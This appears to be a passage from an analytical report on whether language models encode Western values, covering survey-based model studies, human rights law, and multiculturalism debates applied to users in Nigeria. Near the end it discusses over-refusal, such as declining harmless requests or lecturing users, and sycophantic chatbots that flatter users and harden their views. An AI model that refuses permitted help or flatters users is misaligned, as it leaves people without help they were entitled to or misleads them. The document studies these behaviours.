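1. They gave each country a value for each of the five letters. "Western" was a yes-or-no classification based on the work of the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The others were average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, income per head, and a rating of political rights from the American organization Freedom House.
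2. They sampled each model's answers many times and compared the spread of answers with the spread among people in each country. This produced a ranking of countries from most to least similar to the model.
3. They compared that ranking with the ranking of countries on each WEIRD trait. The comparison, called Kendall's rank correlation, gives 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

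The researchers had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge each answer against every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judges agreed. The researchers repeated this with the human rights declaration of ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), the Arab Charter on Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of each model's answers that violated at least one article.

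| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "Democratic" | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

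Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were "2% to 4% more likely" to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. These figures match the differences from GPT-4 in percentage points, which were 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for BLOOM. In relative terms, Qwen gave about 18% more violating answers than GPT-4, and BLOOM about 31% more.

However, the result depends on using GPT-4 for comparison. GPT-3.5, which the researchers call the most WEIRD model, did about as well as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen. The three models closer to WEIRD values averaged 13.5% and the other two 14.8%, a gap of 1.3 points. Under the Arab and African charters, the gap shrinks to about half a point. Under the ASEAN declaration, the less WEIRD models do better by about 1.4 points.

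### How large the gap is against the noise

Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for the violation rates. The percentages move in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests roughly 350 answers per model. On that estimate, GPT-4 gave about 42 violating answers, Qwen 49 and BLOOM 55. In samples of this size, two models with the same underlying rate could differ by up to about 5 points by chance. A test that compared the models question by question might detect smaller gaps, but a gap of 2 to 4 points is by itself weak evidence that the models differ.

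The automated judging adds more uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert on the Universal Declaration settling their disagreements, and found that the automated judges were right about 91% of the time. If the mistakes were random, they would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. But GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged their own answers as well as other models', and any bias towards their own could have skewed the comparison. The two researchers disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination, the subjects on which the study draws its strongest conclusion.

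The figures are no firmer support for that conclusion. In the "Dignity and Equality" theme, the violation rate was 8.2% for GPT-4, 10.2% for GPT-3.5, 10.5% for Qwen, 11.1% for BLOOM and 13.9% for Llama-3. The more WEIRD and less WEIRD models both averaged 10.8%. The researchers' examples are similarly mixed.

| Statement | Models that agreed | Country where such answers were most common | Country where they were least common |
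|---|---|---|---|
| A man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is | GPT-3.5, BLOOM | Kenya | New Zealand |
| A man who cannot father children is not a real man | Llama-3, BLOOM | Zimbabwe | Japan |
| Men should be the ones to provide for the family | GPT-3.5, Qwen | Zimbabwe | Australia |
| Avoiding pregnancy is the woman's responsibility | GPT-3.5 | Zimbabwe | Australia |
| My religion is the only acceptable one | Llama-3 | Jordan | Germany |

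Every one of these statements won agreement from at least one of the more WEIRD models.

Some of the violations also do not express moral judgements. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that election authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, and the judges counted this as a breach of political rights. That answer describes what happens in elections without approving of it. Zhou and colleagues recognize that many survey questions have little to do with human rights and propose a shorter list for future tests.

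The last two columns of the table are stronger evidence than the comparison of models. On these items, people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to give the answers that the judges flagged. A model trained to reproduce majority opinion in Zimbabwe would therefore learn to agree that men should be the providers. This supports the researchers' general warning that better cultural representation can bring discriminatory beliefs with it, even though their five models don't show this happening.

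### Rights in a Western order of importance

A model could accept the Universal Declaration and still interpret it in a Western way. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, covering 24 articles of the Declaration. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and gave them to eleven models. GPT-4.1 then rated the models' written replies from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

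All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. The United States has ratified the UN's covenant on civil and political rights but not the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, so the models may have absorbed an American idea of which rights matter most. Or cutting paid holidays may seem less serious than banning a newspaper, even when the scenarios label both restrictions as severe.

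Most models were also noticeably more willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5's average rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. The researchers used machine translation, which may explain part of this. Still, GPT-3.5 would have given a Hindi speaker and a Spanish speaker quite different views of the same government order, which is hard to reconcile with a model holding one universal standard. Every scenario involved a government restricting rights, so the results don't show how models treat a father or a husband who does the same.

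### Hitting children divides the West

Western countries disagree about hitting children. End Corporal Punishment of Children, an initiative that tracks national laws, counts 70 countries that ban all corporal punishment, including by parents at home. Among them are Kenya, Tunisia, Nepal, Japan, Colombia, South Africa and, since 2025, Thailand. The United States has no such ban. State laws there confirm parents' right to use corporal punishment at home, according to the initiative's country report *USA* (2017, last updated August 2024). Fifteen states also have laws that allow it in schools (Mills, *15 states have laws that allow corporal punishment in schools*, 2026).

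European countries also disagree about smacking. By August 2024, 34 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states had banned it completely (Council of Europe, 2024). Scotland banned it in 2020 and Wales in 2022, but parents in England may still do it, and MyJoyOnline's *Smacking children could lead to lower GCSE grades, study suggests* reports that the government has no plans to change the law. In Switzerland, the right to a violence-free upbringing took effect on 1 July 2026. Le News' *Switzerland enshrines children's right to a violence-free upbringing* (2026) reports that it creates no new criminal offence, so the state can condemn hitting without prosecuting parents for it.

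Bans on corporal punishment are more common in rich countries. Eastleigh Voice's *Long way to go in bid to end corporal punishment by 2030* gives figures from around 2024 showing that about half of high-income countries lacked full legal protection, compared with about 70% of middle-income and over 90% of low-income countries. A critic could therefore argue that a ban reflects the priorities of wealthy societies, though about half of those societies hadn't adopted one.

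Treaty law supports a ban on corporal punishment more strongly than national law does, though only through interpretation. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 19 requires states to protect children from "all forms of physical or mental violence", but neither the article nor the drafting records mention corporal punishment. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted the article as banning it in *General Comment No. 8* (2006). The committee argued that the meaning of a human rights treaty develops over time, and that "all forms" leaves no room for a permitted level of violence.

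The committee defines corporal punishment as any punishment that uses physical force to cause pain or discomfort, "however light". A slap counts, but pulling a child away from a fire doesn't, because the force is protective. When some governments argued that moderate punishment serves a child's best interests, the committee replied that nobody can use a child's interests to justify violating the child's dignity. It told those who believe that scripture requires hitting children that religious practice must respect other people's physical integrity.

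Such comments carry authority but don't bind states. When Singapore joined the convention in 1995, it declared that the treaty did not prohibit the "judicious" use of corporal punishment in a child's best interest. KIDBench, the test of how models answer children, falls between Singapore's position and the committee's. Its rules for Nigeria require a model to distinguish discipline from injury, whereas the committee considers no level of hitting acceptable.

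The committee also traces the legal permission to hit children to Western sources. English common law has for centuries allowed parents a defence of reasonable chastisement, and French law had a "right of correction". Britain took its version to many of its colonies. In many states the same defence once covered husbands who beat their wives and masters who beat their slaves, servants and apprentices. The wording of a Nigerian law that lets a father cane his son may come more from English law than from any Nigerian tradition, although Nigerian families had their own reasons for discipline.

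Public opinion is the weakest support for a universal ban on corporal punishment. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates that adults physically punish 1.2 billion children at home each year, and notes that many people consider it necessary even where it is illegal. A model that disapproves of all smacking therefore disagrees with many parents, including many Americans.

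The argument from harm might persuade some of them. Le News describes a 2016 review of studies covering more than 160,000 children, which linked physical punishment to 13 of 17 bad outcomes, such as aggression and poor mental health. The only apparent benefit was that children sometimes obeyed immediately. But much of this research is observational, and parents may hit difficult children more. MyJoyOnline acknowledges the same limitation in a recent study that followed 19,000 British children. The case against beating a child with a belt doesn't depend on such statistics, and it isn't fair to call a model Western for refusing to help with that. The committee and some evidence support disapproving of a light slap, but there is no worldwide agreement about it.

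### The women's convention and its reservations

International law addresses the mother-in-law's question more directly than any AI company's published rules do. The women's convention requires states to change customs based on stereotyped roles or on the idea that women are inferior. A husband's veto over his wife's job plainly contradicts Article 16, which gives husband and wife the same right to choose a profession and an occupation.

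The convention has 189 parties. The United States signed it in 1980 but has never ratified it, and the United Nations does not list Iran, Somalia or Sudan as parties either. Since so few states have stayed out, most of the 18 economies where the World Bank found that a husband could legally stop his wife from working must have accepted the treaty.

Many states joined the women's convention with reservations, which are statements that they won't be bound by particular provisions. *Reservations*, a guide from the women's rights organization IWRAW Asia Pacific, describes the convention as the most heavily reserved treaty. Algeria accepts article 16 only where it doesn't contradict the country's Family Code. Bahrain has softened its reservations since it joined in 2002, but still says it will implement articles 2 and 16 "without breaching the provisions of the Islamic Shariah". Article 2 is the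 general duty to end discrimination against women in law and practice. In the United Nations' *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW*, an older list, Bangladesh rejects article 2 because it conflicts with Sharia.

Western governments have made reservations too, but on narrower points. Australia, for example, said it couldn't introduce paid maternity leave throughout the country. The difference matters because the convention prohibits reservations that defeat its purpose, and UNICEF's *Reservations to CEDAW* describes reservations on nationality, legal capacity and equality in the family as especially troubling. Some states have formally objected to such reservations. Finland told the United Arab Emirates that the treaty would apply between them without the Emirates benefiting from its reservations.

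The reservations support both sides. Several governments refused the provision that would protect the daughter-in-law, so fewer than 189 have accepted it. But the reservations also show that those governments understood what the provision required, since a state has no need to opt out of a duty that doesn't apply to it. In countries that joined without such a reservation, a model that declines to endorse the husband's veto is following a standard the government accepted.

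The convention doesn't support all the advice that models give wives, though. It protects a woman's freedom to choose, and she may choose her husband's household over an office job. A chatbot goes beyond the convention when it advises her to put her own wishes first or to set firm boundaries with her in-laws, and that advice can much more plausibly be called Western.

### Sexual orientation has less explicit protection

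None of the main UN human rights treaties mentions sexual orientation. Protection depends on interpretation, as it does with corporal punishment, but interpreters have had less relevant text to rely on. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, decided that laws against gay sex in the Australian state of Tasmania violated the right to privacy. It also read the covenant's ban on sex discrimination as covering sexual orientation. The clearest text is European, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names sexual orientation explicitly.

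National laws on same-sex acts remain divided. *Pride Month*, a statement from ILGA World, a worldwide federation of LGBTI organizations, reports that 65 UN member states still criminalized consensual same-sex acts in May 2026. That total had not risen for nearly ten years until Burkina Faso adopted its first ban and Trinidad and Tobago undid a court ruling that had struck its law down, while Saint Lucia decriminalized. The campaign news site Erasing 76 Crimes (2024) counts 66 countries in a list it has kept updating, and says the total had fallen from more than 90 at the start of the century to 63 before the recent reversals.

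About two thirds of UN members, including many outside the West, do not criminalize gay sex. Some of the laws that still criminalize it are also Western in origin. Botswana recently removed provisions left over from colonial rule, more than six years after its courts had struck them down. When a model tells a user that nobody should go to prison for being gay, its position agrees with the Human Rights Committee and most of the world's governments, though not with public opinion in every country.

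By contrast, only 38 countries allow same-sex couples to marry. Polls have found that 92% of people in Sweden support same-sex marriage, compared with 2% in Nigeria. Treaties and majority opinion can't justify a model's support for it in an answer to a Nigerian user. The justification would have to rely on the third test, an argument about equal treatment that Nigerians could accept, and many Nigerians would reply with an argument about what marriage is for.

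Some of the statements that Vicsek and colleagues sent to ChatGPT and Bard contradict more universal judgements than others. Equal legal rights have considerable support in international law, much more than gay marriage and adoption do. Hostility to gay people isn't confined to the countries they used as examples. ILGA World reports that Hungary, a member of the European Union, has amended its constitution and banned Pride marches.

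### Freedom of religion and its limits

The Universal Declaration protects the freedom to change one's religion, but the later covenant on civil and political rights is worded more cautiously. After several Muslim countries objected, its drafters dropped the word "change" and protected the freedom to "have or to adopt" a religion of one's choice. The Maldives joined with a reservation making article 18, which contains this freedom, subject to its constitution, which requires citizens to be Muslim. Saudi Arabia has not joined the covenant.

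The treaties tend to protect believers' worship and dress from government interference. Under article 18, a state may limit religious practice to protect other people's fundamental rights, and for a few other purposes such as public safety. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child relies on the protection of others' rights when it rejects a religious duty to hit children. A state would find it much harder to justify restricting a fast that harms nobody else.

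Human rights bodies can disagree about such limits, as they did over the French ban on face veils. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban, accepting France's argument that it protected the conditions for living together in society. Four years later the UN Human Rights Committee decided that France had violated two women's freedom of religion by fining them for wearing the veil. A model that declined to endorse the ban would agree with the UN committee rather than the European court.

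Survey evidence on religion has little bearing on any of these disputes. The item in Zhou and colleagues' table measures whether people believe their own religion is the only acceptable one, but a person can believe that and still let a neighbour worship elsewhere.

### Whether human rights are themselves Western

Critics reply that the treaties reflect Western values too. Herskovits made that complaint in 1947, before the Universal Declaration was adopted. The United Nations had only 58 members when it voted the following year, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Forty-eight countries voted in favour and none against, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia. If a model's values match the Declaration, a critic can say that the match is no evidence that those values are universal, because both are Western.

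The history is more mixed than this suggests. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were leading members of the drafting commission, and Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, persuaded it to replace "all men" with "all human beings" in the first article. Regional bodies have since reached similar conclusions from their own texts. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child cites a 2003 decision in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that sentencing students to lashes violated the African Charter. It is hard to call that a Western ruling, but states can also write charters that leave more room for local values and national sovereignty, as Zhou and colleagues note about the ASEAN and Arab texts.

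The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor offers a reply that doesn't depend on who wrote what. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), he argues that people can agree on rules of conduct while disagreeing about why the rules are right. He adapts this idea from Rawls, who called such agreement an overlapping consensus. Westerners usually defend rights on the grounds of individual dignity. Taylor describes reformist Buddhists in Thailand who could support much the same protections because they are committed to non-violence and believe that each person is responsible for their own enlightenment.

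If Taylor is right, a judgement can be universal even though the usual argument for it is Western. This suggests that a chatbot declining to help a father who wants to beat his son could appeal to mercy, to the father's duty of care, or to his wish for the boy to respect him without fearing him. It needn't argue that the boy is an autonomous individual.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born scholar of Islamic law, studied what such a consensus would require of Muslims. He thinks a human rights standard won't last in a community unless its members can justify it in their own terms. They must first debate their tradition among themselves, then exchange views with people from other cultures, who must be equally willing to examine their own. In *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), he takes up the method of his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, whom Sudan executed for apostasy in 1985. Both men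 gave priority to the Quran's earlier verses from Mecca, which stress equality and freedom of belief, over later verses from Medina, which they read as rules for a seventh-century state.

An-Na'im sees limits to what reinterpretation can achieve. His example is the amputation of a thief's hand, which human rights lawyers consider cruel and many Muslims consider a command from God. He doubts that a secular argument would lead believers to abandon a punishment set out in scripture, but thinks they might restrict it to conditions that would almost never occur.

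His approach is awkward for a chatbot because he wants insiders to reinterpret their tradition, and a model from a company in California isn't an insider, even if it quotes the Quran well. If it cited only reformers to the father, it would give him a false picture of what scholars of his faith believe. It could truthfully say that the scholars disagree and tell him which ones oppose beating children, without claiming that those scholars' reading is correct.

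Taylor's proposal works best where people already agree about conduct, as most would about crippling a child. He expected agreement on equality between men and women to be harder, because some people's identity depends on the sexes having different roles. The mother-in-law might accept, for her own religious reasons, that nobody may beat a wife for taking a job, and still believe that her son should decide whether his wife takes the job.

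## Who speaks for a community and who bears the cost of a wrong answer

The mother-in-law's belief about her son's authority reaches the chatbot because she is the one typing. Others in her household live under the same norm but may see it differently, and any of them could describe the community to the chatbot in the same words.

Suppose three young wives in Kano, in northern Nigeria, each write to a language model that in their community a husband decides whether his wife works, and that her own husband has told her to turn down a job. Amina thinks the rule is right and wants a gracious letter to the employer. Hadiza thinks it is unfair but has decided to obey, and asks how to live with the decision. Zainab wants the job even if taking it ends her marriage, and asks what she should do first. A model that considered only their community would have no reason to answer them differently.

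### One norm and three users

The table shows what each view would probably have the model do.

| User | Defaults are a bias to remove | Some refusals are an ethical minimum | Adapt up to a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Write the letter and leave the rule alone | Write the letter, because she accepts the norm for herself | Write the letter in the tone her family would use |
| Hadiza | Help her accept the decision | Help her, without saying that her husband is entitled to decide | Help her, and look for ways to raise the question again later |
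| Zainab | Depends on whether the model follows her or her community | Help her take the job | Help her take the job, using what it knows about local law, relatives and risks |

The views hardly differ on Amina's case, but Zainab's case divides the people who call the defaults a bias. Rao and colleagues want the model to reason from the ethical policy in the prompt, so Zainab could supply one that puts her own choice first. Varshney wants communities to choose a model's norms, and a model that her in-laws' community configured might tell her to go home and obey. A model can't respect both Zainab and her community here, though critics often speak of respecting users and respecting their communities as one aim.

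Hadiza's case raises a smaller difficulty. A defender of the ethical minimum might want the model to tell her once that her husband has no right to decide for her, but she already thinks so, and practical suggestions would probably help her more.

A message containing only "I live in Kano and my husband wants me to refuse a job" could come from any of the three. The model can reply with a one-line question about what she wants, without taking a position on Kano.

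### Rights for groups and for the people inside them

Political philosophers have debated a similar problem since the 1990s. They ask whether a liberal state should give minority cultures special rights, such as control over their own family law, when some members suffer under their culture's rules.

The feminist philosopher Okin (1998) argued in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that such rights weigh most heavily on women. Cultural and religious groups often care most about controlling marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, and much of that control happens inside the home, where formal guarantees of equality don't reach. Older women often help to enforce it. In *Susan Okin Responds*, a reply to her critics, Okin explains that an older woman may find it hard to question rules that shaped her whole life, and may feel a need to impose on younger women what she went through herself. Her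 standing also depends partly on having raised her children and grandchildren to follow the rules. This describes the mother-in-law's position well.

Okin therefore wants separate discussions with the women, particularly young women, of any group whose spokesmen claim special rights. Bhabha objects in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that this "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". He adds that liberal values are less foreign to formerly colonized peoples, and less simply a matter of generation, than she implies. Okin answers that she wants to hear dissent that already exists within the group, and points out that young women disagree with one another. In the French dispute over headscarves, some saw the scarf as a positive statement of identity, while others saw it as something relatives or leaders had forced on them.

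A chatbot can talk to a young woman without her elders in the room, as long as nobody else reads her phone, so it is fairly well suited to the kind of listening Okin recommends. But Okin also thinks that women in strongly patriarchal religious groups are deluded if they believe they have equal dignity with men. A chatbot that acted on Okin's view would insult Amina, as would one that acted on Nussbaum's doubts about contented housewives.

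The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two things a group might ask for. External protections shield a minority from decisions of the surrounding majority, for example about its land or language. Internal restrictions limit the basic liberties of the group's own members. He supports many protections and rejects restrictions, with some exceptions. As Okin explains his reasoning, a culture matters because it gives people meaningful options, so a group that forbids its members to choose weakens the case for protecting its culture.

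An adviser could apply the same distinction by helping a user persuade a school to serve halal meals, or a council to print notices in a minority language, while declining to help the mother-in-law keep a young woman at home.

The distinction is harder to draw in private life. Okin says that virtually no culture would pass a test of equal treatment of the sexes inside the home. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, objects that Kymlicka rules out only deliberate restrictions and too easily explains away predictable side effects. Suppose a family expects its eldest daughter to care for her parents. The family means to honour the parents, not to confine her, but she still turns down work abroad. An adviser that treated every such custom as an internal restriction would refuse to help ordinary families everywhere, so an adviser also needs to find out whether the daughter has agreed.

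### The right to leave

The political theorist Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, and sides with multiculturalism. His multiculturalism gives groups no special rights or subsidies, but it also gives the state no authority to reform them. In his view, a group's power over its members is legitimate as long as they acquiesce in it, and they always have the right to leave. If parents force a daughter to marry, for example, the state should annul the marriage when she asks, but it shouldn't remake the family.

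Okin objects that people may acquiesce because they lack power or were raised to feel inferior. Relatives can make it very hard for a daughter to go to the authorities. Kukathas concedes nearly all of this. He admits that many families will bully their daughters, and he thinks a woman who marries out of a sense of duty can be worse off than one whose parents forced her, because it looks as if she chose freely. But he argues that a stronger state may make matters worse, because the people who dominate a small group are also better placed to capture a larger power. He cites Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families, mostly with good intentions.

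Most of this argument is about coercion. Kukathas says that acquiescence doesn't put a practice "beyond serious criticism", and a chatbot can't annul a marriage or remove a child. So his reasons for restraining the state don't require an adviser to withhold its opinion. But he does worry, as the bias critics do, that a single tradition could come to dominate a diverse society, and that worry applies to chatbots.

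If the right to leave makes a group's authority legitimate, members must also be able to use that right. Zainab would need to know whether she could keep her children, who would take her in and how long her savings would last. On Kukathas's own terms, an adviser that withheld this information out of respect for her community would undermine that community's claim to authority.

### Members whom accommodation leaves worse off

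In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar studies people who don't want to leave their communities. She argues that a policy meant to put a minority on equal terms with the majority can make the minority's weaker members more vulnerable, because it gives control over family matters to those who already hold authority in the group. One of her cases is Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico. The tribe denied membership to her children because their father was an outsider, though it admitted the children of men who had married outsiders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court left the membership rule to the tribe.

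Herr (2004) writes in *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism* that many influential Western feminists share this concern about strengthening minority groups. Shachar proposes dividing authority over family law between the state and the group, rather than making Martinez choose between her people and her rights. Neither the state nor the group would have a monopoly, and members could turn to one when the other failed them.

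A chatbot that adapts to "the norm in Kano" can end up favoring the community's dominant members, because the most widely recorded version of a norm is often the one they prefer. This can be a problem even in mild cases. A woman who already disagrees with her relatives about what she wears might not welcome the clothing advice that *NORMCRAFT* added to an answer about sunscreen.

For Hadiza, Shachar's approach suggests looking for other authorities inside the community, such as an imam who thinks wives may work or an aunt who has a job. She would then have choices besides leaving or obeying.

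Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, sees nothing strange in asking Israel to reduce the power Jewish religious leaders hold over Jewish marriages, but he thinks it is very different for a mostly Jewish legislature to rewrite the family law of Israel's Muslims. A chatbot company is as much an outsider in Kano as that legislature is among Muslims. This is another reason for the careful tone Donnelly recommends, though Zainab, unlike someone subject to a law, can ignore what the chatbot tells her.

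### When models let a preference override a norm

*Whose Norms?* (Borah and colleagues, June 2026) tests how models choose when one person wants to depart from a norm. The researchers took norms from two collections, one covering 75 countries and the other 149, and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal reason for not following each norm. They varied the age, gender and country of the two people involved, which produced 318,720 scenarios. The models had to choose the norm if it should take priority, or the personal preference if that was "acceptable".

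That wording makes the preference easy to allow, yet the models usually chose the norm. Mistral-7B-v0.3 allowed the preference in under 1% of scenarios from either collection. Llama-3.1-8B, the most permissive of the six main models overall, allowed it in 34% of scenarios from one and 45% from the other. DeepSeek's rate was 24% in one collection and 2% in the other, so the style of a scenario can matter a great deal.

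Agreement between the two people had a large effect. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which models allowed the preference.

| Model | Only the person acting wants to depart from the norm | Only the other person does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first collection | 35.4 | 37.2 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B, second collection | 9.5 | 0.8 | 61.0 |
| Average of the larger models tested | 1.9 | 8.7 | 26.2 |

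Zainab wants to depart from the norm and her husband's family doesn't, which is the situation covered by the first column of figures. These models were much more likely to set a norm aside when nobody in the scene objected, which is when a dissenter needs the least help.

The researchers read sample justifications, which suggested that models relax norms for mutual or low-stakes preferences but keep them when a scenario involves respect, hospitality, family duty or ritual. The numbers support the finding about mutual preferences better than the one about stakes. Models allowed 24.4% of minor preferences and 23.5% of strong ones, such as those about health or privacy. These groups are rough because they come from keyword matching, but models don't seem to have given much extra leeway for serious reasons to depart from a norm.

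Models treated the same duty differently in individual scenarios. When a Chinese couple wanted to plan their wedding privately, DeepSeek always let them, Llama and Qwen did so 44% of the time, and Mistral and OLMo always told them to involve their families. When a guest at a Korean dinner wanted to decline a cigarette, Mistral always had the guest accept it and smoke with the group, while Qwen always let the guest refuse.

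Models also gave locals less leeway than visitors, allowing the preference in about 12% of scenarios when both people came from the same country and in up to about 17% when the person acting came from abroad. The difference is small, but it disadvantages the insiders whose disagreement the philosophers worry about.

People did the reverse in a companion survey that asked 200 respondents from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations. They chose the norm 66% of the time when the scene was in their own country and 79% when it was in a distant one. Travellers have good reason to be careful, and people at home know which rules they can safely bend.

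When models answered the same survey, Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini chose the norm more often than people did, and OLMo chose it much less often. GPT-5.4-mini departed from the norm in 14% of its choices, while participants' rates ranged from 23% in the United States to 42% in Brazil. In a scene on an Argentine bus, 73% of participants would have kept their seat for comfort, whereas the models always chose to offer it to someone else. Only about a dozen people seem to have answered that question, so the gap for any one scene is uncertain. Even models that often matched the most common answer were a poor guide to which questions were controversial, because the correlation between where people disagreed and where a model's answers varied never exceeded 0.24.

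These results seem to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's audit, in which larger models gave wives individualist advice about their careers. The scenarios in *Whose Norms?* are mostly about etiquette, and each prompt states the norm and forces a choice between two actions. The women in the audit asked an open question and had already said what they wanted. A model may therefore favor the individual in a conversation and the custom in a multiple-choice test, so neither result alone shows which it favors overall.

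### Two kinds of mistake

A model can make a mistake by endorsing a norm that harms someone, for example by telling the mother-in-law that the decision is her son's. It can also make a mistake by refusing to help with a norm that harms nobody, for example by declining to write Amina's letter, or by lecturing a woman who asks how to greet the man her parents have introduced at her request.

These mistakes harm different people. When a model endorses the husband's veto, the mother-in-law leaves satisfied and the young woman loses the job. When it refuses Amina, she is the one who wastes some time and is insulted. Each insult is small, but people whose customs differ from the model's defaults receive them repeatedly, perhaps every week for a devout user.

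Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong endorsement does a hundred times as much damage as a wrong refusal. If a model could only endorse or refuse, it should refuse whenever more than about one such request in a hundred came at the expense of someone who hadn't agreed. It would then turn away nearly everyone, including Amina. *Whose Norms?* acknowledges this defect in its forced choice, noting that real decisions often involve compromise.

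Helping without endorsing avoids the trade-off for Amina, who gets her letter. The mother-in-law's message puts pressure on someone else, so the right response also depends on whether that person has a say. A clarifying question may not settle this, because the mother-in-law may not answer truthfully.

### Whether advice changes minds and refusals lose users

The harm done by a wrong endorsement depends partly on whether people listen. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked for their own verdict on such a case. The advice influenced their judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect. The experiment used an early ChatGPT and artificial dilemmas on which few people have settled opinions, so advice would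 probably have less effect on someone who has held a view for decades.

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* are closer to a family quarrel. Participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. Those whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This suggests that a model that agrees with the mother-in-law could harden her position, even if it couldn't have persuaded her to change it. Like most such research, these experiments measured what people said soon afterwards, not how they later treated a relative.

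The same participants trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This indirectly supports Vicsek and colleagues' point that companies have a commercial incentive to agree with users. How a model declines also affects users' reactions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated replies to requests that a model might refuse. Giving general information without the risky details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Neither study shows how many users leave for good after a refusal, or whether religious users leave sooner than others.

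These incentives push developers towards endorsing harmful norms. Amina can complain about a refusal, give the reply a bad rating or switch to another chatbot. The young woman whose mother-in-law got a persuasive script never sees the conversation, so she can't rate it. A company that learned only from its users' reactions would hear about unnecessary refusals much more often than about harmful endorsements.

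Some users also lose more than others when a reply drives them away. The mother-in-law can ask her son, her neighbours or her imam, and most of them may agree with her. Zainab may have nobody at home she can safely ask. If the model answers her first message with a lecture about respecting her husband, or refuses because the subject is culturally sensitive, she might not write again.
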